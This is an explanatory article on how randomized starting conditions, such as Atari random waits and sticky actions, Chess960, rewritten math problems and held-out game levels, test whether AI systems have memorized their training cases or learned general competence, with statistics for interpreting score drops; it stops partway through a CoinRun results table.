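# Randomized Starting Conditions as a Test of Memorization in AI Systems

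## Starting conditions, memorized skill and general competence

An AI system can score well on a task because it memorized what works in the situations it met during training, or because it learned a method that also works in other situations. The score alone does not show which is the case. Researchers therefore often change the system's starting situation and check whether the score holds. They have run this kind of test on game-playing programs, robots, chess players and language models that solve mathematics and programming problems.

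The clearest example comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Most are deterministic, so the same key presses from the same start always lead to the same outcome. Human players rarely notice, because many games generate pseudo-random numbers while the title screen is up, and people wait for different lengths of time before pressing start. A program starts without this varying delay, so it can find one good sequence, store it, and replay it without using the picture on the screen. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) made such an agent wait for a random time before playing. Its score changed in 60 of 61 games (it had already scored zero in the other), and it did worse overall because its stored key presses no longer matched the enemies' positions.

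A *starting condition* is the state or input from which a system must act, such as a board position, a game level, or the numbers in a word problem. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a starting condition, chosen at random or by a researcher. *Memorized skill* is success that depends on having seen the same or a nearly identical case in training. *General competence* is success that carries over to cases of the same task that were not in training. The replaying Atari agent has only memorized skill, and only for a single case.

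Both definitions depend on whether the system would still have succeeded if that case had been missing from its training. Some researchers test this directly by training one model with a given example and another without it, then comparing what the two do, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Retraining for every example takes far too much computation, so in practice researchers leave out whole blocks of data. Outsiders cannot retrain a company's model at all. Testers can instead change the starting condition, which takes much less computation, so that the test differs from the case in the training data.

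Whether a skill is memorized or general matters most to people who must predict how a system will behave in untested cases. No test covers more than a small fraction of the possible cases; chess alone has roughly $10^{43}$ possible positions, by a classic estimate. A system's score on a sample of positions fairly predicts its performance on the rest if its skill is general, but only on cases close to the training data if its skill is memorized. The person relying on the score seldom knows which cases those are. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) makes the same point about text, that one must distinguish recall from creation to know when to trust a model's output. Pure replay is the least reliable, because the same sequence of events hardly ever recurs outside a simulator, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out.

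### From exact recall to general procedures

Memorized skill and general competence are the ends of a scale, and most systems that people care about sit somewhere between them.

Exact recall is at one end of the range. Researchers usually test a language model for it by giving the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. A looser test divides the number of edits needed to turn the model's output into the original by the length, and treats any result under a chosen threshold as a match. The reuse of close patterns falls further along the range. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which models patch together memories from training passages that only partly overlap. A chess player does something comparable when a new position has a familiar pawn structure and a plan from other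 games still works. The far end is a procedure that works on any case, such as long multiplication, which works on any two numbers.

The scale is fairly easy to build in chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) first collected positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, which a model should be able to handle by recall alone. They then played random legal moves from the normal start and kept the resulting positions that were not in the database. These still look somewhat like positions from real games. Finally, they placed kings and other pieces on random squares, so that little of the chess material in a model's training data should help directly. The grading depends on an informed guess about what that training data contained.

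Some tasks that have rules, even arithmetic, may not belong at the general end of the range from memorized skill to general competence. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split a language model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) into components and removed those that the model used more for reciting training text than for other text. The model then recited less, but it also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, while its logical reasoning largely survived. This suggests that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialized parts of the network, some of which are also used for recitation, though it does not show that the model had stored individual sums. Facts are also hard to classify, because a model that has stored the capital of France can still use it in sentences it has never seen.

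Memorization and general competence can coexist. Classical learning theory treated memorization as the opposite of generalization, a sign that a model had fitted noise. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, cites more recent research in which memorization looks more like a prerequisite for generalizing well. A chess program may have memorized twenty opening moves and still play the middlegame competently. Whether a system memorizes is therefore usually too coarse a question, and it is more useful to ask how far its success extends beyond the cases it has stored.

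### How systems are trained, and on what

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. It assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on an enormous body of text this way, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

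A game-playing agent often learns by reinforcement learning from the start. At each step it observes the state of the game, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Training shifts it towards actions that raise its total reward over time. Its training data come from its own experience, so if every episode begins in the same state, it learns only from what it can reach from there.

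A system's *training distribution* is the range of cases it trained on and how often each occurred. A case that appears rarely or never in that distribution is *out-of-distribution*. The system's *generalization gap* is the difference between its score on training cases and its score on unseen ones. An agent that finishes 95 percent of its training levels and 60 percent of new ones has a gap of 35 points. Pleiss and colleagues use the same name for a ratio of the two results, so their figures are not comparable with gaps measured as differences. A researcher who trains an agent on 200 game levels knows the distribution exactly and can calculate the gap, but hardly anyone outside the company can do this for a commercial language model.

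Disclosure laws have not made it much easier to find out what a model was trained on. California has required developers since January 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early statements broad and vague. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, so readers can't tell whether the training data included a particular exam question. Companies have reasons to disclose little. Copyright holders are suing AI developers over training data, and xAI has challenged the California law in court, arguing among other things that it exposes trade secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose.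 The average fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. Training data were among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. One exception to this secrecy is the OLMo-2 models, which Merullo and colleagues chose because their pre-training text is open to inspection.

That overlap is called *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because researchers publish tests on the web, other people discuss the answers there, and developers collect the web for training. Contamination makes recall possible but not certain, since models seldom memorize word for word a passage that appears only rarely in their training data, according to research that Xiong and colleagues review. A high score on a contaminated test therefore reflects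 some mixture of recall and competence, and outsiders cannot directly measure how much of each. Testers can change the starting conditions without access to the training data, although someone still has to judge how unfamiliar the new case is.

### Chess960, Elo ratings and Stockfish

Memorization was a problem for chess players long before it was one for computers. *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* (Colodro, 2026) notes that the first 15 to 20 moves of elite tournament games often follow known theory. Well over an hour may therefore pass before a player has to work out a move at the board. The Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt suggested shuffling the pieces as early as 1792. In June 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer announced the version that caught on, which he said was meant to make memorized openings useless. Players now mostly call it Chess960 or Fischer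 Random.

The rules appear in FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules*, from the international chess federation. The pawns stand where they always do. White's other eight pieces go on the back row in random order, provided that the king stands somewhere between the two rooks and the bishops stand on squares of opposite colours. Black's pieces mirror White's. There are 4 squares for one bishop and 4 for the other, then 6 for the queen and 10 ways to put two knights on the five squares left over. The king and rooks fill the last three squares in the only permitted order, which gives

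$$4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 10 = 960$$

starting positions. The ordinary setup is one of them, number 518 in the standard list. Play then follows the normal rules, with an adjustment for castling, the combined move of king and rook: wherever the two pieces began, they finish on the squares where castling would have put them in ordinary chess. A human player cannot realistically learn 960 sets of openings. For a computer 960 is not a large number, so what defeats a grandmaster's memory need not defeat a machine's.

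Measuring play from unusual starts takes a yardstick. One is the *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength, computed from results against rated opponents. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64 percent, and one rated 200 points above has an expected score of about 76 percent. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. Because the formula uses only rating differences, a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. A rating of 2,000 on a chess website is therefore not equivalent to a rating of 2,000 from FIDE.

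Researchers can use a chess engine, a program that searches ahead and evaluates positions, to grade single moves instead of whole games. Most studies use Stockfish, a free, open-source engine. It evaluates positions in centipawns, which are nominally hundredths of a pawn. In recent versions, an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equal opponent, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16. The *centipawn loss* of a move is how much it worsens the player's position in the engine's evaluation. If a player stands at +40 and the chosen move leads to −110, the loss is 150. Pleiss and colleagues treat a move with a loss under 10 as practically as good as the engine's own choice, and one with a loss far above 100 as a blunder.

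Stockfish can also help test whether random starts in Chess960 are simply harder than the ordinary one. Colodro reports a study in which the physicist Marc Barthelemy ran the engine on all 960 positions. White's average advantage was about 0.30 of a pawn, and the ordinary setup scored almost exactly that. On a measure of how hard it is to tell the best move from its rivals, the ordinary setup was at the 47th percentile. Averaged over many random starts, Chess960 therefore looks like a reasonably fair comparison with ordinary chess. A single start may not be, even if it closely resembles the ordinary setup. The most demanding of the 960 differs from it only in that one rook and one bishop have swapped places.

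### Four kinds of change

Discussions of these tests often group together changes that make quite different demands on a system. A school problem shows the differences. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. How many rolls are left? The answer is 22.

A *new start under the same rules* changes the numbers to 7 trays of 15 rolls, with 48 sold. The method is the same but the answer is now 57, so a system that has only stored "22" gets it wrong. Chess960 and the idling Atari agent are also examples of this kind of change.

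*New surface details* change the story but keep the numbers. The baker becomes a librarian who fills 6 shelves with 12 books each and lends out 50, and the answer is still 22. A system that has tied its answer to the word "rolls" may fail, but one that recognizes the original problem can answer correctly from memory, so success here is weaker evidence of general competence than success with new numbers.

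With a *changed rule*, the baker counts in base 9, where "12" means eleven and "50" means forty-five. The correct answer, written in base 9, is 23. Researchers call this a *counterfactual task*, a familiar task with one of its usual rules changed. It requires more than the other two changes do, because even a general procedure for ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong result when applied as usual. Someone who fails it may still solve every baker problem in base 10.

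A *newly written task* is one that was unpublished when the developers collected the training data, such as a problem from last week's programming contest. Using such tasks is the most direct way to avoid contamination, at least from exact copies. But a new task has no original version to compare it with, so a lower score may only mean that the new problems were harder.

A real test can fall into more than one of these categories. Chess960 changes the starting position and slightly changes the castling rules, so a program that knows only ordinary castling can make an illegal move for a reason unrelated to memorized openings.

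## What a change in score can and cannot show

Suppose a language model solves 90 of 100 published mathematics problems. A tester changes the numbers in every problem, and the model now solves 80. The obvious explanation is that the model had memorized some of the originals, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The new problems were not in the training data, and having seen the old ones does not help with them.
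2. The new problems are as hard as the old ones for a system that has memorized neither.
3. The system understands the new problems, and the form its answers must take, as well as it understood the old.
4. The fall is larger than chance alone would often produce.

The same premises apply to testing a chess program with a shuffled back row or a robot in a rearranged room. If any of these premises is false, the score may fall even if the system hasn't memorized anything, or stay the same even if it has.

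### When a premise fails

If the new problems were in the training data, a model's score may hold steady because the model recalls those problems too. Using a generator does not rule this out, because a developer can train on the generator's output. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model turns a published problem into a template, along with one program that draws new values and another that computes the answer. Because the same templates can produce training data, *VeRA* advises developers to document any such use and to keep back fresh draws or whole templates for testing.

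A model that has never seen the new version of a question may still benefit from having seen the old one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested this by deliberately contaminating models. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks, trained them on the questions of five benchmarks, and tried 20 ways of updating those questions. Most of the updates reworded, translated or rearranged a question without changing its meaning. An update counted as resistant if training on the original questions didn't change which updated questions a model got right. No single update was significantly more resistant than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks.

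How much the new problems should differ from the old ones depends on the kind of memorization the tester wants to detect. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses reworded questions to detect a model that has memorized the exact wording, and new questions of the same type to detect one that has memorized the particular problems, however they are phrased. A different test of the same subject can reveal a model that does well only on one benchmark, although small differences between the two tests can also change the score.

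Unequal difficulty is probably the most common problem, since changing the numbers in a question can easily make it harder. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Numbers drawn at random usually don't, so a model could know the method perfectly and still make a mistake in the longer calculation.

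Even careful matching can leave a new test harder than the old one. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on a later replication of it. Its creators had tried to match new pictures to old ones by how often people judged that a picture fitted its label, but they estimated those rates from a limited number of judgments. Some pictures got higher estimates than they should have by luck, and selecting for high estimates favoured those pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained.

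Selection can also make the new problems easier than the originals. If a test includes only problems that strong models failed, some of those failures were bad luck, and models will tend to score higher on newly written problems. Cheng and colleagues rewrote a set of olympiad problems that its makers had filtered in this way. They meant to make the problems harder, but the average score rose from about 32 to 45 percent, which they attribute partly to the filtering. A test with this bias could hide a good deal of recall.

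A system may also misread the new problems, or answer them in a form that the scoring program cannot read. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had solved a competition problem about complex numbers. When given the same problem in seven other forms, including a table of answer options, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, the model got two right and three wrong, and the scoring program found no answer in the other two. Missing answers like these lower the score but are hardly evidence of memorization. Bean and colleagues advise testing such side skills separately, for instance by checking whether the model can use the required answer format on questions it can certainly answer.

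The three wrong answers are not clear evidence of memorization either. Bao and colleagues compared how inconsistently a model answered rewordings of a problem with how many other models failed that problem. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.56 on two sets of competition problems, and still 0.42 and 0.55 among only the problems the model had originally solved. So a problem that a model solves once and then fails when it is reworded may be near the limit of the model's ability.

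### From a fall in score to a share recalled

Suppose for now that the premises hold. Let $m$ be the share of the old items that the system answers from memory, always correctly, and let $g$ be the probability that it solves any other item by working it out. Memory is no use on the new items, so

$$\text{old} = m + (1-m)g, \qquad \text{new} = g,$$

and therefore

$$m = \frac{\text{old} - \text{new}}{1 - \text{new}}.$$

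For the fall from 90 to 80 percent this gives $0.10 / 0.20$, or 50 percent.

The system can recall half the test and still lose only ten points on new items, because it solves 80 percent of those. It would have solved about 40 of the 50 recalled items without memory, so only the other ten or so successes depended on it. The fall in score measures how much memory inflated the result, while $m$ measures how often the system used memory.

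The formula rests on assumptions beyond the four premises. Recall must always give the right answer, and the recalled items must be as hard as the rest. A system that remembers an old item must also do as well on its variant as on any other new item. This last assumption is doubtful, because Cheng and colleagues report models that solved an original problem and then carried a feature of its solution, such as a square grid, over to a variant where it no longer applied.

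If $m$ is the share of items the system recalls and $h$ is the probability that it solves the variant of a recalled item, the score falls by $m(1-h)$. With $h = 0.8$, as the formula assumes, a fall of ten points means that $m$ is 50 percent. If the system always repeats the old answer and that answer is now wrong, then $h = 0$ and the same fall means that $m$ is only 10 percent. The fall is therefore the smallest possible value of $m$, provided that the new items are no harder than the old ones.

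If the new items are harder, there is no such minimum. Suppose the system recalls nothing and the new items are ten points harder for it. It scores 90 percent on the original items and 80 percent on the new ones, as before, but now $m = 0$. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish this case from the one in which it recalled half the test.

### Control groups

A control group can separate difficulty from memory. It consists of systems or people who take both versions of the test and cannot have memorized either. Suppose the control group's score falls by seven points. The new items are then seven points harder, and a system that scores 80 percent on them without help from memory should score 87 percent on the old ones. The comparable new score is 87 instead of 80, and

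$$m = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 23\%.$$

This correction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers the tested system's score by as many points as the control group's. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they compare the change in one group with the change in another. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies their method to language models whose intermediate versions are available. It compares the change in performance on text a model has just trained on with the change on text it has not, and assumes that performance on both would have changed equally without the training.

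The assumption is risky when the control group is much weaker than the tested system. If the control group's score falls from 50 to 43 percent, its errors rise from 50 to 57 per hundred, an increase of 14 percent. If the tested system's errors also rise by 14 percent, its 20 errors per hundred on the new items correspond to about 17.5 on the old. The comparable score is then 82.5 percent, and $m$ is 43 percent instead of 23. This choice of scale matters much less when the control group scores close to the tested system.

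Dekoninck and colleagues estimate inflation from reference models instead of assuming a fixed number of points. They run about 20 reference models on the original test and a comparison test, then fit a curve that predicts the original score from the comparison score. In their illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the comparison test and 72 percent on the original. The curve predicts about 37 percent on the original, so they estimate that the score is inflated by 35 points. The reference models may themselves have memorized parts of the original, which would raise the predicted score and make the estimated inflation too small.

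Models older than a test are an appealing control because they cannot have trained on it. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) used them with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers wrote new questions by hand in the same style and ran four checks that the two sets matched. Three tested whether people, a trained classifier or a measure of similar meaning could tell the sets apart. The fourth compared the scores on both sets of three models from before TruthfulQA's release, and found no significant difference. Newer models did worse on the new questions, some by as much as 16 points.

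The fourth check was weaker than it sounds. For two of the three old models, the margin of error was seven or eight points, so the new questions could have been several points harder without anyone noticing. Old models are also generally weaker, and a model that already fails most questions can't score much lower on harder ones. Haimes and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving the old models example questions and allowing them several answers. Their largest gaps are probably too big for difficulty to explain, but difficulty might explain a gap of five points.

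Control items can replace control systems. Cheng and colleagues ran 16 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and on rewritten versions of them, and the average score fell by 14.2 points. They rewrote Beyond-AIME, a set of similarly hard but less widely used problems, in the same way, and the score fell by only 1.0 point. The fall on AIME 2024 was therefore 13.2 points larger. By the recall formula, this excess gives an $m$ of about 46 percent, or about 13 percent if memory of an original always leads to a wrong answer on its variant.

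Scores on the newer AIME 2025 fell by 7.1 points, half as much as on AIME 2024, although the rewriting had changed both years' problems by similar amounts. We would expect this if models are more familiar with problems that have circulated more, and a general fault in the rewriting would be hard-pressed to explain it. But the control set, Beyond-AIME, contains different problems, and rewriting may have removed convenient numbers from AIME 2024 that Beyond-AIME never had. Scores on a third set, the school problems of GSM8K, also held steady, but those problems are so easy for current models that memory could hardly have raised the scores. Cheng and colleagues propose a stronger test in which the rewritten problems come from a competition newer than every model's training data. If familiarity explains the fall, scores on those problems should not change.

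### How much of a fall could be chance

Two tests of equal difficulty rarely give exactly the same score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random sample from a much larger supply. If a system answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

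With 100 separate items per version, the standard error is 3 points for the old score of 90 percent and 4 points for the new score of 80 percent. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 20 points. The corresponding range for $m$ is about zero to 75 percent, even if all the other assumptions hold.

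These figures may still be too optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that standard errors of this type are usually too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A single year of the AIME has 30 questions. With 30 separate items per version, the same ten-point difference would have a standard error of 9 points.

Pairing each item with its own variant reduces the noise. With separate items, the new set may happen to contain more hard problems. A variant of a hard problem is usually hard as well, so when the tester subtracts one result from the other, much of this variation cancels out. Suppose that 12 of the 100 items go from right to wrong when the numbers change, and 2 go from wrong to right. The fall is still ten points, but its standard error is now

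$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.02 - 0.10^2}{100}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}.$$

If the results on originals and variants were unrelated, about 18 items would change in one direction and 8 in the other, and the standard error would again be 5 points. The gain in precision depends on how closely the result on each variant matches the result on its original.

A tester can reduce the noise further by asking each question several times, because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In his example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, a difference in their scores must be about 11 points to be significant. If it compares the models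 question by question and averages many answers to each, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang compares two models on one test, and a single model's results on originals and variants may agree less closely. Repeated answers also cannot make up for using too few problems.

Testing several variants of each problem helps for a similar reason, but the variants do not count as separate problems. A hundred problems with five variants each give 500 answers about only 100 problems. Miller shows that ignoring this grouping can make the calculated standard error as little as a third of its correct value. A simple remedy is to average the scores on each problem's variants, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

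Cheng and colleagues calculated the interval for their excess fall, 9.9 to 16.4 points, from the variation among 16 models that all answered the same 30 AIME problems. The interval is good evidence that similar models would also do worse on these variants, but it does not account for the chance that another 30 problems would have given a different result.

Small tests can also miss a real drop in score. With 100 separate items per version, a true drop from 90 to 85 percent would be statistically significant only about one time in five. Many published comparisons give the reader no way to judge this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

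### Ways to measure the change

Researchers summarize the change in score in several ways, and the same results can look mild or severe depending on which summary they use. The table uses the paired example, in which the system solves 90 originals and 80 variants, including 78 items it solves in both versions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | old score − new score | 10 points |
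| Ratio | new score ÷ old score | 0.89 |
| Share of solved items that survive | solved in both ÷ solved originally | 78/90 = 0.87 |
| Memorization score | (solved originally − solved in both) ÷ all items | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| All versions right | solved in both ÷ all items | 78/100 = 0.78 |

The difference in scores is the easiest measure to interpret, and the recall formula uses it. But gains and losses cancel out, so a system that started failing ten items and passing ten others would show no change. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results item by item. Their measure of *fidelity* is the share of items on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update. If fidelity is low, the update has changed what the test measures, even if the average score stays the same.

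A ratio is useful for comparing systems at different levels, but its size depends heavily on whether it compares scores or errors. A fall from 90 to 80 percent cuts the score by one ninth and doubles the errors. Ratios of errors also become unstable when a system makes few errors on familiar cases. In the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 played better on both random and familiar positions when it reasoned for longer, but the ratio of its average loss per move on random positions to that on familiar ones rose from about 16 to 25.

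The share of solved items that survive a change leaves out items the system never solved, which say little about memory. On its own it can mislead when the system solves very few. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, combine it with accuracy. They call the surviving share the consistency ratio, CR, and define a memorization score as

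$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{consistently correct}}{\text{total}},$$

where Acc is the share of original puzzles that the model solves, and a puzzle is consistently correct if the model also solves it after a small change. The change must leave the underlying principle intact and the difficulty about the same. Without the accuracy factor, a model that guessed two puzzles out of 100 and failed both variants would get the highest possible score. With it, the score is 0.02. A low score can therefore mean either that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so Xie and colleagues say that one must check its accuracy too.

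The score is also above zero for a system that has memorized nothing. If such a system has probability $g$ of solving each version, independently, it will solve the original and fail the variant with probability $g(1-g)$. That is 0.09 for a system that is right 90 percent of the time, and 0.25 for one that is right half the time. A score of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence of memorization by itself. It is more informative when compared with the model's score on puzzles it cannot have seen, which Xie and colleagues also calculate for the models they train. For the same reason, a system's failure on a single changed item does not prove that it had memorized the original.

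The strictest measure gives credit for a problem only if the system solves every variant. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) recommends this rule, with up to five variants per problem, because someone who understands a problem should be able to solve it with other numbers. But the rule lowers scores even when the system recalls no answers from memory. A system that solves each variant independently with probability 0.9 solves all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The paper also reports the ordinary average over variants, and one model's score fell by 2.6 percent on that average and by 22.9 percent under the strict rule.

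How far the strict score falls depends on how the errors are spread across problems. A system that always solves 90 of 100 problems and never solves the other ten scores 90 percent under either rule. A system that fails at random on a tenth of all attempts scores 90 percent on average but 59 percent under the strict rule. The strict score therefore measures reliability, which matters in its own right. To use it as evidence of memorization, a tester would need to apply the same rule to the original problems, asking each one five times and giving credit only if all five answers are correct.

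## Game-playing agents and robots trained on known levels

Game agents and simulated robots give the clearest evidence about memorization, because researchers usually know what the agents and robots trained on and can hold back some levels for the test. If a program generates the levels, researchers can also make the training and test levels equally hard on average, which is rarely possible with exam questions. Early Atari researchers tested agents on the same game they had trained on, from the same opening state, and took several years to work out which changes would expose memorization.

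### Stored key presses in Atari games

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator through which programs can play some 60 games. In its original form, it started every game in the same state and added no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this. The Brute stores a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered, each traced from the start of the game. Because the games are deterministic, it needs to try an action only once at a given point to learn the result. It follows the best path it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better path. It doesn't apply what it learns about one screen to similar screens.

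Under one evaluation method, the Brute beat the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games. A five-game comparison included DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much reward each action will bring. The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders but much lower in the other three games. A high score from the fixed start was therefore poor evidence that an agent could play the game.

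DQN's developers made their agent do nothing for a random number of steps before each test game. In Hausknecht and Stone's study, a random wait disrupted an agent that had stored a single sequence of actions. But a method like the Brute still does well, presumably because it can store a good sequence for each waiting time. In some games, such as Freeway, the wait has no effect.

A second remedy starts the agent partway through a human player's game. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took 100 starting points per game from a professional's play and had DQN continue from each. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and the professional gets 100. By their tables, DQN scored lower than in the test with idle moves in 43 of 49 games. In Asterix, its score fell from 70 to just below zero. The professional did nearly as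 well in Asterix from the new starts as from the ordinary one (7,536 points against 8,503), so the new starts were probably not much harder. In Freeway, DQN stayed level with the professional in both tests, and in Breakout it scored more than ten times as high as the professional in both.

These falls are hard to interpret precisely because the tests differed in other ways. The first stopped after five minutes of play and the second after thirty, including the time the human had already played. Late starts also leave fewer points to win, as in Pong, where a full game offers 21. Comparing DQN with a human who faced the same conditions removes some of these differences, but probably not all. Nair and colleagues also trained a version of DQN that gathered experience from 100 copies of the game at once. In Asterix this version fell only from 75 to 43. They suggest that it generalized better because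 it had seen many more states, which fits the idea that ordinary DQN had learned to play only from positions it usually reached.

Starting from human positions has the same weakness as idle moves, since everything after the start is still deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* therefore recommends *sticky actions*, which add randomness throughout the game. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$, the emulator carries out

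$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. In other words, a quarter of the time the emulator repeats the last action. If a stored sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 percent. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for a late key press at the next step. The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions.

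| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Each algorithm was scored under the same condition it trained in, so the sticky columns show what it could learn under that condition. The Brute loses most of its score in every game, while DQN never loses more than about 11 percent. For DQN, this rules out only the kind of memorization the Brute uses, and doesn't show that DQN learned to play these games in general.

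### Random starts in familiar mazes

An agent can also memorize a level without memorizing a sequence of key presses. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tests for this with a maze game. The agent moves around a grid, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative rewards. The maximum total reward in any maze is 2.1. A number called a seed determines each maze's layout, so the researchers could train agents on one set of seeds and test them on a separate set.

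Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the simplest mazes all reached the maximum score of 2.1 on their own training mazes. On unseen mazes, the best agents in each group averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, respectively. The training score therefore does not indicate which agents can handle a new maze.

To measure how much the agents could memorize, Zhang and colleagues then removed the rule. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. An object's appearance no longer predicted its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still averaged 2.0 out of 2.1, while those trained on 10,000 averaged 1.2. As expected, all of them did badly on unseen mazes.

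These agents are a good check on the Atari remedies because the researchers knew the agents had memorized their training mazes. Zhang and colleagues put them back in those mazes and added sticky actions, a random starting square, or both. The scores stayed high. Under sticky actions, an agent that had trained on only 10 mazes and failed on unseen ones scored almost as well as one that had trained on 10,000. The randomness moved the agent slightly off its usual path, but it could still recognize the maze and find its way to the right objects.

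A random start exposes an agent that has memorized a list of key presses, because the list no longer works, but it does little to expose one that has memorized a particular maze, because that knowledge is just as useful from another square. To detect that, the tester has to change the maze. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test levels even for games that already contain randomness.

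They also compared two kinds of neural network. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they tend to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, which fully connected networks do not. After training on 100 ordinary mazes, both kinds had perfect training scores, but on unseen mazes the convolutional networks averaged 1.2 and the fully connected networks 0.9. A larger convolutional network scored 1.4 on unseen mazes, even though it was better than the fully connected one at memorizing 10,000 mazes with random rewards. A network that can memorize a great deal can evidently still learn a rule when there is one.

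### CoinRun and the number of training levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes CoinRun, a simple platform game that OpenAI researchers designed to measure the generalization gap. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle or an enemy. The game generates each level from a seed. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

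The researchers drew training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. In each episode the agent played a level picked at random from its set, and every agent trained for 256 million time steps. They then tested each agent, with no further learning, on levels from the same generator that were not in its training set. Another agent trained on a new random level in every episode, about two million in total. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a larger and a smaller network.

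| Training levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen | Gap | Smaller network, training | Smaller network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
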